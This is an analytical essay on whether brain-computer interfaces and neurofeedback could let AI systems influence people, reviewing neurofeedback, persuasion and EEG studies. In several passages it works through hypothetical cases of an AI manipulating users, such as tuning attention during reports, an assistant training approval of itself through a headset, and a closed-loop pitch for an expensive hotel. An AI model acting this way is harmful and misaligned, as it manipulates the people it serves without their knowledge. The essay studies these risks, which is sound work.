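Finger speed doesn't seem to set the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube before solving it with their eyes covered. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives roughly 12 bits per second for perception alone. Rates for other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

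The eyes therefore already supply far more than a person can use, so a faster input would not remove the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that he would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

The exact figure is disputed. Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, puts the ceiling nearer 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, though he accepts it for conscious tasks. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so people might think faster than the measurements show. But even if the estimate were five times too low, people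 would still be very slow compared with computers.

This weakens the case for linking to an AI to keep up with it, but it offers much less protection against influence, because important choices can involve very little information. A vote between two candidates is a single bit. Growing up surrounded by vertical stripes reorganised part of the visual cortex in kittens, yet Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens had learned only about two bits about the angles of lines around them.

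### Steering a belief while a person forms it

Someone could influence a belief without writing it into the brain, by shifting a person's attention, mood or sense of reward while the person forms the belief in the ordinary way. Ramirez's team did something similar. The mouse formed its own memory of box A, and the researchers only reactivated that memory while giving the mouse foot shocks in a different box.

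Suppose someone asks an AI whether to trust a bank. They start out undecided, and the AI shows them ten honest reports, five favourable and five unfavourable, all equally strong. If each favourable report doubles the odds that the person trusts the bank and each unfavourable one halves them, they end where they began, at 50%. Now suppose stimulation makes the person slightly more attentive during the favourable reports and slightly less during the others. Each favourable report then multiplies the odds by 2.2, and each unfavourable one divides them by only 1.8. The final odds are

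(2.2 ÷ 1.8)⁵ ≈ 2.7,

which is a 73% chance of trusting the bank.

Tom's problem doesn't arise here. The person can say which reports convinced them, and the belief fits with everything else they know because they reconciled the two themselves. The AI also needs no information about how the brain stores the belief. It only has to choose whether to raise or lower the person's attention to each of ten reports, which is ten bits in total.

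The multipliers are invented, and nobody has shown that stimulation can change a person's view of a real question in this way. But some parts of the process have been demonstrated. Ultrasound has made people respond more strongly to wins, and well-timed electric current has helped patients remember particular words.

The method would work only for beliefs that the person could have reached anyway. No shift in attention would convince Tom that he grew up with a brother. But an influencer will usually want people to believe something more plausible, such as that a loan is good value or that the AI gives sound advice.

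## Decoded neurofeedback and learning without knowing what is learned

Decoded neurofeedback (DecNef) changes a brain without putting anything into it, unlike the methods described so far, which all deliver something such as current, ultrasound or light. A scanner records a person's brain activity, and a computer rewards the person whenever that activity resembles a pattern the researchers have chosen. Over several days, the person learns to produce the pattern more often, without knowing what it stands for.

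This is a problem for niplav's view that read-only links are mostly safe from takeover. A read-only device may be able to change the brain it reads if something the person wants depends on what the device reads.

Participants in ordinary neurofeedback are told more about its purpose. Furnari, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback*, give the example of smokers who look at pictures of cigarettes while trying to shrink a bar that tracks activity in a brain area associated with craving. They know what the bar means and why they want it smaller. In DecNef, the target is a detailed pattern of activity rather than an overall level, and nobody explains it to the participants.

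### The training step by step

A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers scan someone in several known states, for example while they look at stripes tilted at 10°, 70° or 130°.
2. A program called a classifier learns to tell the states apart. For each state, it gives every small block of the scanned area a positive or negative weight.
3. The researchers choose one state as the target and keep the choice secret.
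4. On a later day, the person lies in the scanner with no tilted stripes on the screen and tries to change their brain activity somehow.
5. The classifier estimates how likely it is that this activity came from the target state. A few seconds later, a disc appears on the screen, and its size shows the estimate. Bigger discs earn more money.
6. The person repeats this, typically hundreds of times over several days. The researchers then test whether the person's perception or feelings have changed.

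Let *xᵢ* be the activity in block *i*, *wᵢₖ* the weight of that block for state *k*, and *bₖ* a constant. The classifier gives each state a score,

*zₖ* = *bₖ* + Σᵢ *wᵢₖxᵢ*

and turns the scores into likelihoods. With three states, the likelihood of the target, state 1, is

*p*₁ = e^*z*₁ ÷ (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + e^*z*₃).

If all three scores are equal, *p*₁ is 33%. If the target's score is one point above the other two, *p*₁ is about 58%, so the disc is larger. Most experiments with classifiers use only two states (*Semantic fMRI neurofeedback of emotions*, 2024), so the feedback shows which of the two the activity resembles more.

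Because some weights are positive and others negative, making the whole area more active does little to raise the score. The person has to produce the right pattern, and at first this happens only by chance. Similarly, Olds's rat had to wander the right way before Olds could reward it.

### Sharper stripes and a colour that was not there

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011) reported the first demonstration in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*. They used the three tilts above and recorded from the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They randomly assigned each of ten participants one tilt as a target. Four participants trained for five days and six trained for ten days. Their only instruction was to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to enlarge the disc.

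Before and after training, participants tried to identify the tilt of stripes partly hidden by visual noise. At one of the four noise levels, they got better at recognising their target tilt but not the other two. People who had produced more of the target pattern in total improved more, with a correlation of 0.87. Six other people took the tests without training and did not improve significantly, but this is a weak comparison because they also missed days of practice and rewards. The comparison between tilts is more convincing, because general practice or motivation should have helped with all three.

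Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, accepts that people improved but proposes that the visual cortex may have stayed the same while the brain learned to make better decisions from its signals. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rewrite a chosen brain region, but less to someone worried about influence, because under either explanation the training changed people's judgements without their knowing which ones.

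DecNef can also create an association between two things. In *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas*, Amano, Shibata and colleagues (2016) showed 12 people grey vertical stripes and rewarded them when activity in their early visual cortex resembled the activity produced by seeing red. After three days, they judged the tint of stripes that ranged from slightly green to slightly red. They now tended to call neutral grey stripes red if they were vertical. Six untrained people showed no such shift. The effect was still there three to five months later.

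The training also unintentionally made grey horizontal stripes look slightly green. Amano and colleagues suspect this happened because the classifier was trained to distinguish red from green. Participants were therefore rewarded for activity that was "more red than green" instead of simply red, which may have changed the balance between the neurons that process the two colours. If so, the reward trained what the classifier measured, which differed slightly from what the researchers intended.

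In their commentary *Neuroscience: Incepting Associations*, deBettencourt and Norman (2016) took the result as a sign that the early visual cortex can learn associations of this kind. They also noted that the dense connections between brain regions make it hard to isolate what any one region contributes to learning.

### Liking, confidence and fear

The experiment closest to manipulation used faces. For *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues asked people to rate 400 faces from one to ten, then scanned their brains while they rated faces again. They used the scans to build a classifier that estimated the ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain. Over three days of training, they showed each person 15 faces which that person had rated as neutral.

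Twelve people saw a bigger disc when their brain activity suggested that they liked the face, and another 12 saw a bigger disc when it suggested that they disliked it. Both groups received identical instructions. After training, the first group liked the 15 training faces more than before, and the second group liked them less. Neither group changed its ratings of 15 other neutral faces that weren't used in training. Six people who saw the training faces without neurofeedback didn't change their ratings either, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the result.

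The change was specific to the faces used in training. Electrical stimulation mostly shifted people's general state, whereas here the researchers chose both the face and the direction of the change. They did this by showing the face just before each attempt, the same method as brightening someone's mood while a particular flat is on the screen. But the final test came only 20 minutes after the last training session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new preferences lasted.

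In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) tried to change how sure people feel. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and rated their confidence from one to four. Ten of them then trained for two days towards high confidence and two days towards low confidence, about a week apart. Half started with high confidence and half with low.

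Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of 20 cases, nine of ten for the upward training and seven of ten for the downward. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would have gone as intended about 0.6% of the time. That figure assumes the two results from each person are independent, which they may not be, because someone whose confidence drifted up in the first week might well drift back down in the second, and both changes would count as successes.

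In the first week, upward training raised confidence by about 0.4 points on the four-point scale. Downward training lowered it by roughly 40% as much, and both effects were smaller in the second week. Accuracy didn't change. Raising confidence without improving accuracy could be useful to an AI, since people who feel sure are less likely to check, but this experiment tested only low-stakes judgments about dots.

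In *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016) first taught 17 healthy people to fear red and green stripes by pairing both with electric shocks until both colours made them sweat. Over the next three days, participants looked at grey stripes and earned money when activity in their visual cortex resembled the activity produced by seeing one of the two colours. The team then gave a few shocks without warning to revive the fear, and showed the colours again. Participants sweated less at the targeted colour than at the other one, and their amygdala also responded less to it.

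They managed this with only slight control over their own brains. The likelihood of the target colour averaged 50% on the first day, which is chance, then 59% on the second and 57% on the third. But it varied widely between attempts, so people still saw the full range of disc sizes.

Nobody reported feeling afraid during the training, which is the method's main attraction as a treatment. Koizumi and colleagues say that days of training in a brain scanner reduced people's fear of coloured stripes about as much as in experiments where people see the frightening thing repeatedly without a shock. This counts against premise 4, that a neural link would add a lot to ordinary channels.

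### A trial with people who have phobias

In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested the method on people who each had phobias of at least two kinds of animal, such as spiders and snakes. A computer chose one animal as the target and another as a comparison, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Participants had one, three or five training sessions.

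The team built the classifier without showing participants the animals they feared, by using scans from 22 people without phobias. Those people looked at 3,600 pictures of animals and objects from 40 categories. The participants saw the same set without the pictures of animals they feared. The team used a program to match the two groups' brain responses to the pictures both had seen, which made it possible to translate activity from one brain into another. The program could then estimate the brain activity that spiders would produce in someone who had seen none in the scanner.

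This shows that a recording from one person can serve as a template for someone else, at least for how an animal looks, which weakens one of the obstacles to writing beliefs into a brain. However, people's visual responses to spiders are probably much more alike than their brain activity when they trust a bank.

The pandemic cut the trial short, and the main analysis covered 18 people instead of the planned 30. Its results were mixed:

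| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Amygdala response to pictures | Fell more for the target animal than for the comparison animal (p = 0.033) |
| Speed on a task that phobic pictures slow down | Improved more for the target animal, but just short of significance (p = 0.055) |
| Fear that participants reported | No significant change for either animal |
| Sweating | Not testable, because the nine people with complete data showed no clear response even before training |

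The amygdala result is weaker than it first appears. The response to the comparison animal fell almost three quarters as much as the response to the target, although that drop was not significant on its own. After training, the amygdala responded about equally to both animals, so the larger drop for the target reflects its somewhat higher starting level.

Cushing and colleagues predicted before the trial that reported fear would stay the same, because it had stayed the same in an earlier study. They suggest that automatic reactions and the conscious feeling of fear may depend on different processes. A patient would presumably want to lose the feeling as well, or at least be able to stay in a room with a spider. The trial didn't test how participants behaved around real animals.

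In 2025, Sithara and colleagues criticised the trial in a letter to the journal. Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2025) summarise and answer the criticisms in *Response to: Examining the therapeutic potential and risks*. One criticism was that the biggest improvements came from outliers. They reply that the amygdala result remains significant without the most extreme participant (p = 0.038). Another was that participants might have got used to the feared animals by meeting them in daily life. They reply that this should have reduced the fear participants reported, but reported fear did not fall.

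The letter also noted that amygdala responses rose in a third of participants and seemed to increase in the group with five sessions. Cushing and colleagues reply that neither pattern is statistically significant. This answer is weaker than the other two because each group had six people, so a real difference could easily go undetected. Both sides agree that a larger study should settle the question. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* describes a trial of 60 people that will also measure whether they approach or avoid the animals, and will retest the participants four weeks later.

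### A version without the scanner

Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Improving interference control without conflict exposure*, replaced the scanner with fNIRS, the portable method that shines light through the scalp. They used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. A classifier learned to recognise each person's brain activity during these mismatched words. Twenty people then trained to produce that activity for 25 minutes a day on three days, with no words on the screen. The 25 people in the sham group did the same, but with classifiers that the team had deliberately made less accurate by giving them less data.

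After training, the mismatch slowed the trained group by 67 milliseconds, down from 93. The sham group's delay stayed at about 95 milliseconds. A week later, the mismatch still slowed the trained group less than the sham group.

It isn't clear that the neurofeedback produced the benefit in the way the theory requires. If people learn by producing the target pattern more often, their scores should rise, but scores did not increase significantly in either group or differ between the groups. The benefit also didn't carry over to another test of self-control, in which people have to stop an action they have already begun. The result is encouraging for cheaper equipment, but it doesn't yet show that a headset can do what Shibata did with a scanner.

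### Not knowing the target and not knowing about the training

Descriptions of DecNef often say that people learn "unconsciously", which can mean several things. After most of these experiments, researchers asked participants what they thought the disc had measured, and nobody gave an answer close to the truth. When researchers explained the options and asked participants to guess their own target or group, they did no better than chance. In Cortese's experiment, five guessed right and four guessed wrong.

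With so few participants, such tests can't rule out that some of them had an idea of what they were being trained on. In Koizumi's experiment, 62.5% guessed the target colour correctly, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. But it is also the result one would expect if a quarter of the participants knew the answer and the rest guessed. None of them mentioned colours or stripes when describing what they had tried, which counts against this. However, Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans (2020), in *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning*, warn that people questioned at the end of an experiment may have forgotten things or may not think them worth mentioning.

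Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans also object to calling the whole procedure implicit. DecNef participants know that they are in training, that the disc depends on their brain activity, and that they should try to make it bigger. They lack only an idea of how. Other experiments hide more:

| Type of training | Knows they can influence the feedback | Knows it depends on brain activity | Has an idea of what to do |
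|---|---|---|---|
| Most neurofeedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DecNef | Yes | Yes | No |
| A puzzle that brain activity secretly completes | Yes | No | No |
| Sounds that seem to be random | No | No | No |

The last row describes *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity* (Ramot, Grossman and colleagues, 2016). The researchers told 16 people that the experiment was about how the brain responds to rewards. Participants lay in the scanner with their eyes closed, heard pleasant sounds that won them money and unpleasant ones that lost it, and pressed a button after each. In fact, the sounds depended on which of two visual areas was more active, one that responds to faces or one that responds to places. Some participants heard the pleasant sounds when the face area was more active, and the others heard them when the place area was.

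Eleven of the 16 participants thought the sounds were random, four thought they might depend on their mood or how quickly they pressed the button, and one suspected neurofeedback. Ten heard more good sounds than bad ones over the five days. This is weak evidence of learning by itself, since 16 coin tosses would produce ten or more heads about 23% of the time. But in those ten people, activity during rest also shifted towards the rewarded area after each day's training. Ramot and colleagues had not used the rest scans to select these ten, so the shift is better evidence that they had learned something.

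The evidence still depends partly on a separate analysis of the people for whom the training seemed to work, and it concerns activity and connections in the brain, not anything the participants saw, felt or chose. The Weizmann Institute's *Learning without One's Knowledge* quotes the team calling the changes "very mild and transient". Ramot and other colleagues later used a puzzle instead of sounds and reported in *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback* (2017) that the training changed the links between distant brain networks in 15 of 17 people. Some came back a year later, and the changes did not seem to have faded.

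The clearest effects on what people see and feel come from experiments whose participants knew they were in training and were trying to succeed, while experiments that hid the training mainly show changes in the brain. The difference matters because a person who knows about the training can refuse it, even without knowing what it is for.

### How far to trust experiments this small

The effects look large. Dividing the usual test statistic, *t*, by the square root of the number of people gives the average change in units of how much the change varied between people:

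| Experiment | People | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the target tilt | 10 | 1.8 |
| Seeing grey vertical stripes as red | 12 | 1.1 |
| Liking faces more | 12 | 1.4 |
| Liking faces less | 12 | 1.0 |
| Feeling more confident | 10 | 1.4 |
| Feeling less confident | 10 | 0.6 |
| Sweating less at the target colour | 17 | 0.6 |

These figures measure how consistent a change was, not how much it would matter. If everyone's rating of a face rose by about a tenth of a point, the figure in this table would be very large.

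Small samples also inflate reported effects. With ten people, a result is significant on an ordinary two-sided test only if the average change is at least 0.7 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.4, the experiment would usually miss it, and any significant result would overstate it by a factor of nearly two or more. Since journals tend to prefer significant results, the true effects are probably smaller than those in the table.

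Some of the experiments also left out people for whom the method was unlikely to work. Cortese's team scanned 17 people and trained ten. Some of the others could not or would not return, and some had brain patterns that the classifier read too poorly. The team argues that it had to exclude those with poor readings because training can't work without a good classifier. That is reasonable for a test of whether confidence can change independently of accuracy, but it means the result doesn't show how many people the method would work on. Cushing's team screened 274 people to find 23, though the trial's entry rules, such as having a severe enough phobia or being safe to scan, excluded most of the rest.

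Screening would be less of a problem for someone with bad intentions. A company with a million users could train only those whose brains were easy to read.

Mitsuo Kawato, a neuroscientist at the ATR research institute in Kyoto, co-authored all the scanner experiments on stripes, colour, faces, confidence and fear, as well as the phobia trial. He is also an inventor on ATR's patents for the method, as the papers on faces and phobias disclose. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the phobia trial's blinding offers some protection against bias. But a successful repeat of the face experiment by researchers with no connection to Kawato would be stronger evidence than another variation by him and his collaborators. Ramot's and Zeng's teams provide some independent support for the general idea of training people by rewarding brain activity, though neither repeated one of these experiments.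 Zeng and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Iordan and colleagues used a scanner and neurofeedback to teach people new visual categories.

### Precision, covertness and persistence

Furnari and colleagues, who work in law and psychiatry at Yale, think these results are strong enough to worry about, for three reasons. Neurofeedback can be precise, changing how much someone likes some faces and not others. It can be covert, because people don't know what they are learning, and in Ramot's study they didn't know they were learning at all. Its effects can also last for weeks or months, and some patients' symptoms have kept improving after training ended.

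In one of their examples, a company trains people to like a candidate's face, which might win the candidate some votes because voters respond to how candidates look. Another example is about shopping. Someone who buys a product because of a misleading website may later feel cheated, but someone trained to want the product will be pleased with it and have no reason to complain. Douglas would presumably call this training mental interference, since it works equally well whether or not the product is any good.

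Each feature has experimental support, but mostly from different experiments. The face experiment was precise, but its participants knew they were in training and were tested after 20 minutes. The colour association lasted for months, but it concerned stripes. Ramot's training was the most covert, but it isn't known to have changed anyone's preferences. A campaign to change votes would need all three features at once, and they would have to work on a face that people already had opinions about. Shibata's team used faces that people felt neutral about.

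People would also have to undergo the training. Furnari and colleagues accept that scanners are too expensive and inconvenient for use outside laboratories, but they worry that researchers can develop a procedure in a scanner and then transfer it to cheaper equipment. Researchers have already done this for the amygdala. By recording EEG and fMRI at the same time, they found an EEG signal that tracks its activity, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder that trains people with this signal. However, some of the detailed patterns that DecNef uses may be impossible to read through the scalp, and the amygdala signal measures a general level of activity, not a response to one face.

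Furnari and colleagues propose repeating the face training with three groups to test whether a warning would help. One group would be told the purpose before training, another after training but before rating the faces, and the third not at all. If warnings weaken the effect, requiring companies to disclose such training could protect people. But people who know the purpose might learn faster, in which case a warning would make things worse.

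They would also like to know how the effect grows with practice. If it levels off after a few days, there is a limit to what anyone could achieve this way. If it keeps growing, a device that people wear every day could have a much stronger influence than these experiments suggest.

### What an AI could add

An AI could give people much more practice. Zeng's participants trained for 75 minutes in total, and someone who wore a headset while working with an AI assistant would exceed that on the first morning. The AI could also replace the disc and the money with points in a game, or with praise or a quicker answer from an assistant. Ramot's puzzle study suggests that people can learn from feedback they believe has nothing to do with their brain.

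Building classifiers might become easier too. Cushing's team used data from 22 people's brains to identify the pattern for "spider" in another person's, and models trained on recordings from thousands of people might do this for more things, with less data from each new person. An AI could then look for useful targets by itself. It might find that a brain pattern tends to come before a purchase and start rewarding that pattern, without anyone knowing what it means.

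But a pattern that comes before a purchase doesn't necessarily cause it. The pattern might only reflect that the person has already decided to buy, or is reaching for the mouse, in which case rewarding it would achieve nothing. The AI would have to test each candidate pattern on real people. Amano's greenish stripes suggest that even rewarding a pattern that does cause purchases could have side effects, which an AI that measured only purchases would not notice.

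DecNef is also of little use to an AI for giving someone a new belief because, as with stimulation, there would be no recording of the belief to use as a target. It would work better for training how someone feels about something they already know, such as a brand or the AI itself.

That last kind of training could happen by accident. Suppose an assistant reads its user's approval from a headset, and its developers reward it for pleasing people. It might learn to give its warmest replies just after the headset detects approval. Those replies would then reward the brain activity that goes with approving of the assistant, much as the disc rewarded the activity that went with liking a face. The training would be far messier than in a laboratory, because the headset would often misread the user and the user would be thinking about many other things. But the assistant would have months to do it,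 and Shibata's participants changed their minds about faces in three days.

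## What brain signals would add to AI persuasion

An assistant that reads its user's approval from a headset can also talk to that user, like any chatbot. Premise 4 requires the headset to add much to the assistant's influence. Whether it would do so depends on how persuasive AI already is and how well a machine can read a person's feelings during a conversation.

### How persuasive AI already is

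*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

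| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with control | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and earned more if they persuaded more. For the coaching, they spent about eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

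The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A brain signal would help an AI understand the listener, but it wouldn't give the AI more facts, and understanding the listener doesn't seem to be what gave the AI its lead.

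The AI also increased donations in another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

Much of the AI's influence fades. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, its effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

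People in these experiments knew that someone wanted to discuss a policy with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use of a dishonest assistant. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

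A coupled AI would usually be in the same position as the covert chatbot. A headset might detect when its user was receptive, but the AI would still need a reason to bring up economic policy. Even if better timing doubled the covert effect, it would be only about 2 points. Shopping could be different, because people often ask an assistant directly which product to buy.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects measured in studies have not shown up in the real world, although any political campaign could use the technology. This is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment because covert campaigns are hard to observe, but it supports the same conclusion.

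### How much it helps to know the listener

Personalisation means adapting a message to its recipient, and brain data would offer a new way to do it. Existing methods have had modest results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. Some AI systems received the listener's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, while others were trained on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

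Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so knowing the listener added about as much as one and a half extra facts. *Just the Facts* (2026), on AI conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories, also suggests that facts account for most of the persuasion. Belief fell by 3.8 points when the AI had to argue without facts, and by 9.1 points when it used them and people had been warned that it would try to persuade them.

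Other studies are more favourable to personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study by Salvi and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison varies both the persuader and the personalisation, so it can't show how much the personal information contributed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer result from Matz and colleagues, who found that matching AI-written messages to people's psychological profiles increased how much they were willing to pay or donate.

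*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the studies disagree because they personalise messages in different ways. A message can signal that it is meant for the reader, tell readers something about themselves, or address whatever is keeping them from being persuaded. Brain signals would be most useful for the last, if they could show what that was.

None of this sets a firm limit on what a brain link could add, because a brain signal, unlike age or party, could change with every sentence of a conversation. An AI that knows someone's politics can choose a better opening, and with a brain signal it could also detect that they have just become doubtful and change what it says next. The 2025 experiments offer some evidence that responding matters, since they found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. However, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence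 that either interaction or tailoring was much more persuasive than one generic message.

A lasting link would also mean frequent contact with the AI, which affects people even if the AI can't read brain signals. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it knew anything about them.

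### Reading emotions from EEG

To decode emotions from brain signals, researchers usually start by recording EEG while people view film clips or pictures chosen to provoke feelings. They label each stretch of the recording with either the emotion the clip or picture was meant to cause or the viewer's own rating. Many use two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). A program then learns which features of the signal go with which labels.

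Gkintoni, Aroutzidis and colleagues (2025), in *From Neural Networks to Emotional Networks*, reviewed 64 studies and describe the main features:

- Band power is the strength of the signal at different speeds, from delta waves (0.5 to 4 cycles a second) to gamma waves (30 to 100).
- Frontal asymmetry compares the two sides of the front of the head. A common measure is ln(*R*) − ln(*L*), where *R* and *L* are the power of alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles a second) on the right and left. If *R* is 20% higher than *L*, the result is 0.18.
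- Event-related potentials are brief responses to a particular event, such as a picture appearing. They are so small that researchers have to average many repetitions to see them.
- Connectivity measures track how closely the activity in different regions moves together.

Event-related potentials would be hard to use in persuasion because they require repetition, and an AI says most of its sentences only once. The other features don't require repetition, but they are ambiguous. High arousal could mean that the listener is excited by an offer or angry about it.

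Some of the studies in the review report accuracy above 90%, especially when they combine EEG with other bodily signals. How impressive that is depends on the test. When a program only has to choose between pleasant and unpleasant, guessing would be right half the time. If researchers split the recording made during each film clip into short pieces, then train the program on some and test it on the rest, it may recognise the test pieces because they come from the same few minutes of recording, regardless of what the person felt.

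The hardest tests use people whose data the program wasn't trained on. People's skulls and brain folds differ, so the same activity looks different at the scalp. People also react differently to a clip and use rating scales differently. Training and testing on the same person avoids much of this, but the signals can still change from day to day because the cap sits a few millimetres further back or the person slept badly. Outside the laboratory, electrical noise from the muscles used in talking and chewing can swamp the brain signal. Gkintoni and colleagues name inconsistent labels, differing procedures and unstandardised datasets as further obstacles to widespread use. Even with electrodes inside the patient's brain, Scangos's team reached only 77% accuracy.

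High accuracy can also mislead when the emotion is rare. Suppose a listener has doubts in 50 out of 1,000 moments, and a decoder is right 90% of the time, both when the listener has doubts and when they don't. The decoder will catch 45 of the 50 moments of doubt, but it will also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950, so about two thirds of its warnings will be wrong.

### Would a headset add anything to a camera?

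An AI can already learn a lot about how someone feels from their face, their voice, and what they type, so EEG should be judged by what it adds to these. Gkintoni and colleagues found that combining EEG with other signals works well, but that finding alone doesn't show how much the EEG contributes. Measuring that would require removing the EEG from the combination and seeing how much accuracy fell.

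A simple calculation shows how little a second signal might add. Suppose a camera and microphone can tell whether a listener is interested 75% of the time, and EEG can tell 65% of the time. Assume that interest and boredom are equally common and that the two make mistakes independently. If both indicate interest, the odds that the listener is interested are

(0.75 ÷ 0.25) × (0.65 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 5.6 to 1,

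or about 85%. If the camera indicates interest and the EEG indicates boredom, the odds are 3 ÷ 1.86, or about 1.6 to 1, so the AI should still believe the camera. The EEG therefore never changes the AI's best guess, and overall accuracy stays at 75%.

EEG could still help the AI judge when to be confident. The two signals would agree about 58% of the time, and an AI that could wait might try to persuade only at those moments. EEG would also be more useful when the camera picked up little, such as when someone read silently with a blank face. Gkintoni and colleagues suggest that EEG may suit natural settings better than faces or speech do, because those require a suitable context and suffer from background noise. That seems optimistic, because jaw movement easily disturbs EEG.

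### Rosenberg's thermostat

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg draws on control theory to describe how an AI might use such readings. Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system at a chosen target. In a thermostat, for example, a sensor measures the temperature of the house and a controller compares it with the target. The difference, called the error, determines whether the heating comes on.

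In Rosenberg's version, the controller is a generative AI, and it acts on a person instead of a house. Its target is an "influence objective", such as getting the person to buy a particular car. The sensors could include cameras, microphones, eye-trackers and EEG. The AI adjusts its tactics after each of the person's reactions, forming a closed loop.

His main example involves augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects to what the wearer sees. Someone wearing them in a coffeehouse overhears an AI-generated couple at the next table praising their new car. The wearer is in effect taking part in the conversation without knowing it, because the couple respond to changes in the wearer's attention. They say more about performance when attention rises during talk about the engine, and they change the subject when it drops during talk about the sound system.

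Rosenberg thinks this could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed. His chapter presents an argument, not an experiment. He lists several advantages that an AI would have over a human listener, including knowing the person's interests, reading their emotions and having far more information to draw on. Experiments on persuasion so far mostly support the advantage of having more information.

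The comparison with a thermostat also has a weakness. A thermostat can measure the temperature it is meant to control, but no sensor measures willingness to buy a car. An AI that adjusted its pitch according to signs of pleasure might make the listener happier without persuading them to buy.

### One conversation with a perfect decoder and a noisy one

Suppose an AI travel assistant is trying to persuade a traveller to book an expensive hotel. The traveller's willingness starts at 30 on a scale of 100 and the target is 90, so the error is 60. The AI can mention four selling points: the view, the food, the quiet and the free cancellation. Only messages about the quiet affect this traveller, and each one raises their willingness by 10 points. If the decoder shows that the last message worked, the AI stays on the same subject. Otherwise, it picks one of the other three at random.

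With a perfect decoder, the AI might describe the view, find that the reading stays at 30, and switch topics. By luck it tries the quiet next, and the reading rises to 40. It then talks about thick walls, the distance from the road and the lack of a nightclub. After six messages the traveller's willingness is 80 and the error has fallen to 10.

Now suppose the decoder is right only 65% of the time. The AI describes the view, the decoder wrongly reports interest, and the AI describes the view again. This time the decoder correctly reports no interest, so the AI moves on to the quiet. The traveller's willingness rises to 40, but the decoder misses it, so the AI drops the one subject that was working and describes the breakfast buffet instead.

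If *p* is the chance that the AI is on the right subject and *a* is the decoder's accuracy, the chance for the next message is

*ap* + (1 − *p*)*a*/3.

The first term covers staying on the right subject, and the second covers leaving a wrong one and landing on the right one. Starting from one in four, this gives the following averages for six messages:

| Decoder accuracy | Average rise in willingness |
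|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 15 points |
| 65% | 21 points |
| 75% | 25 points |
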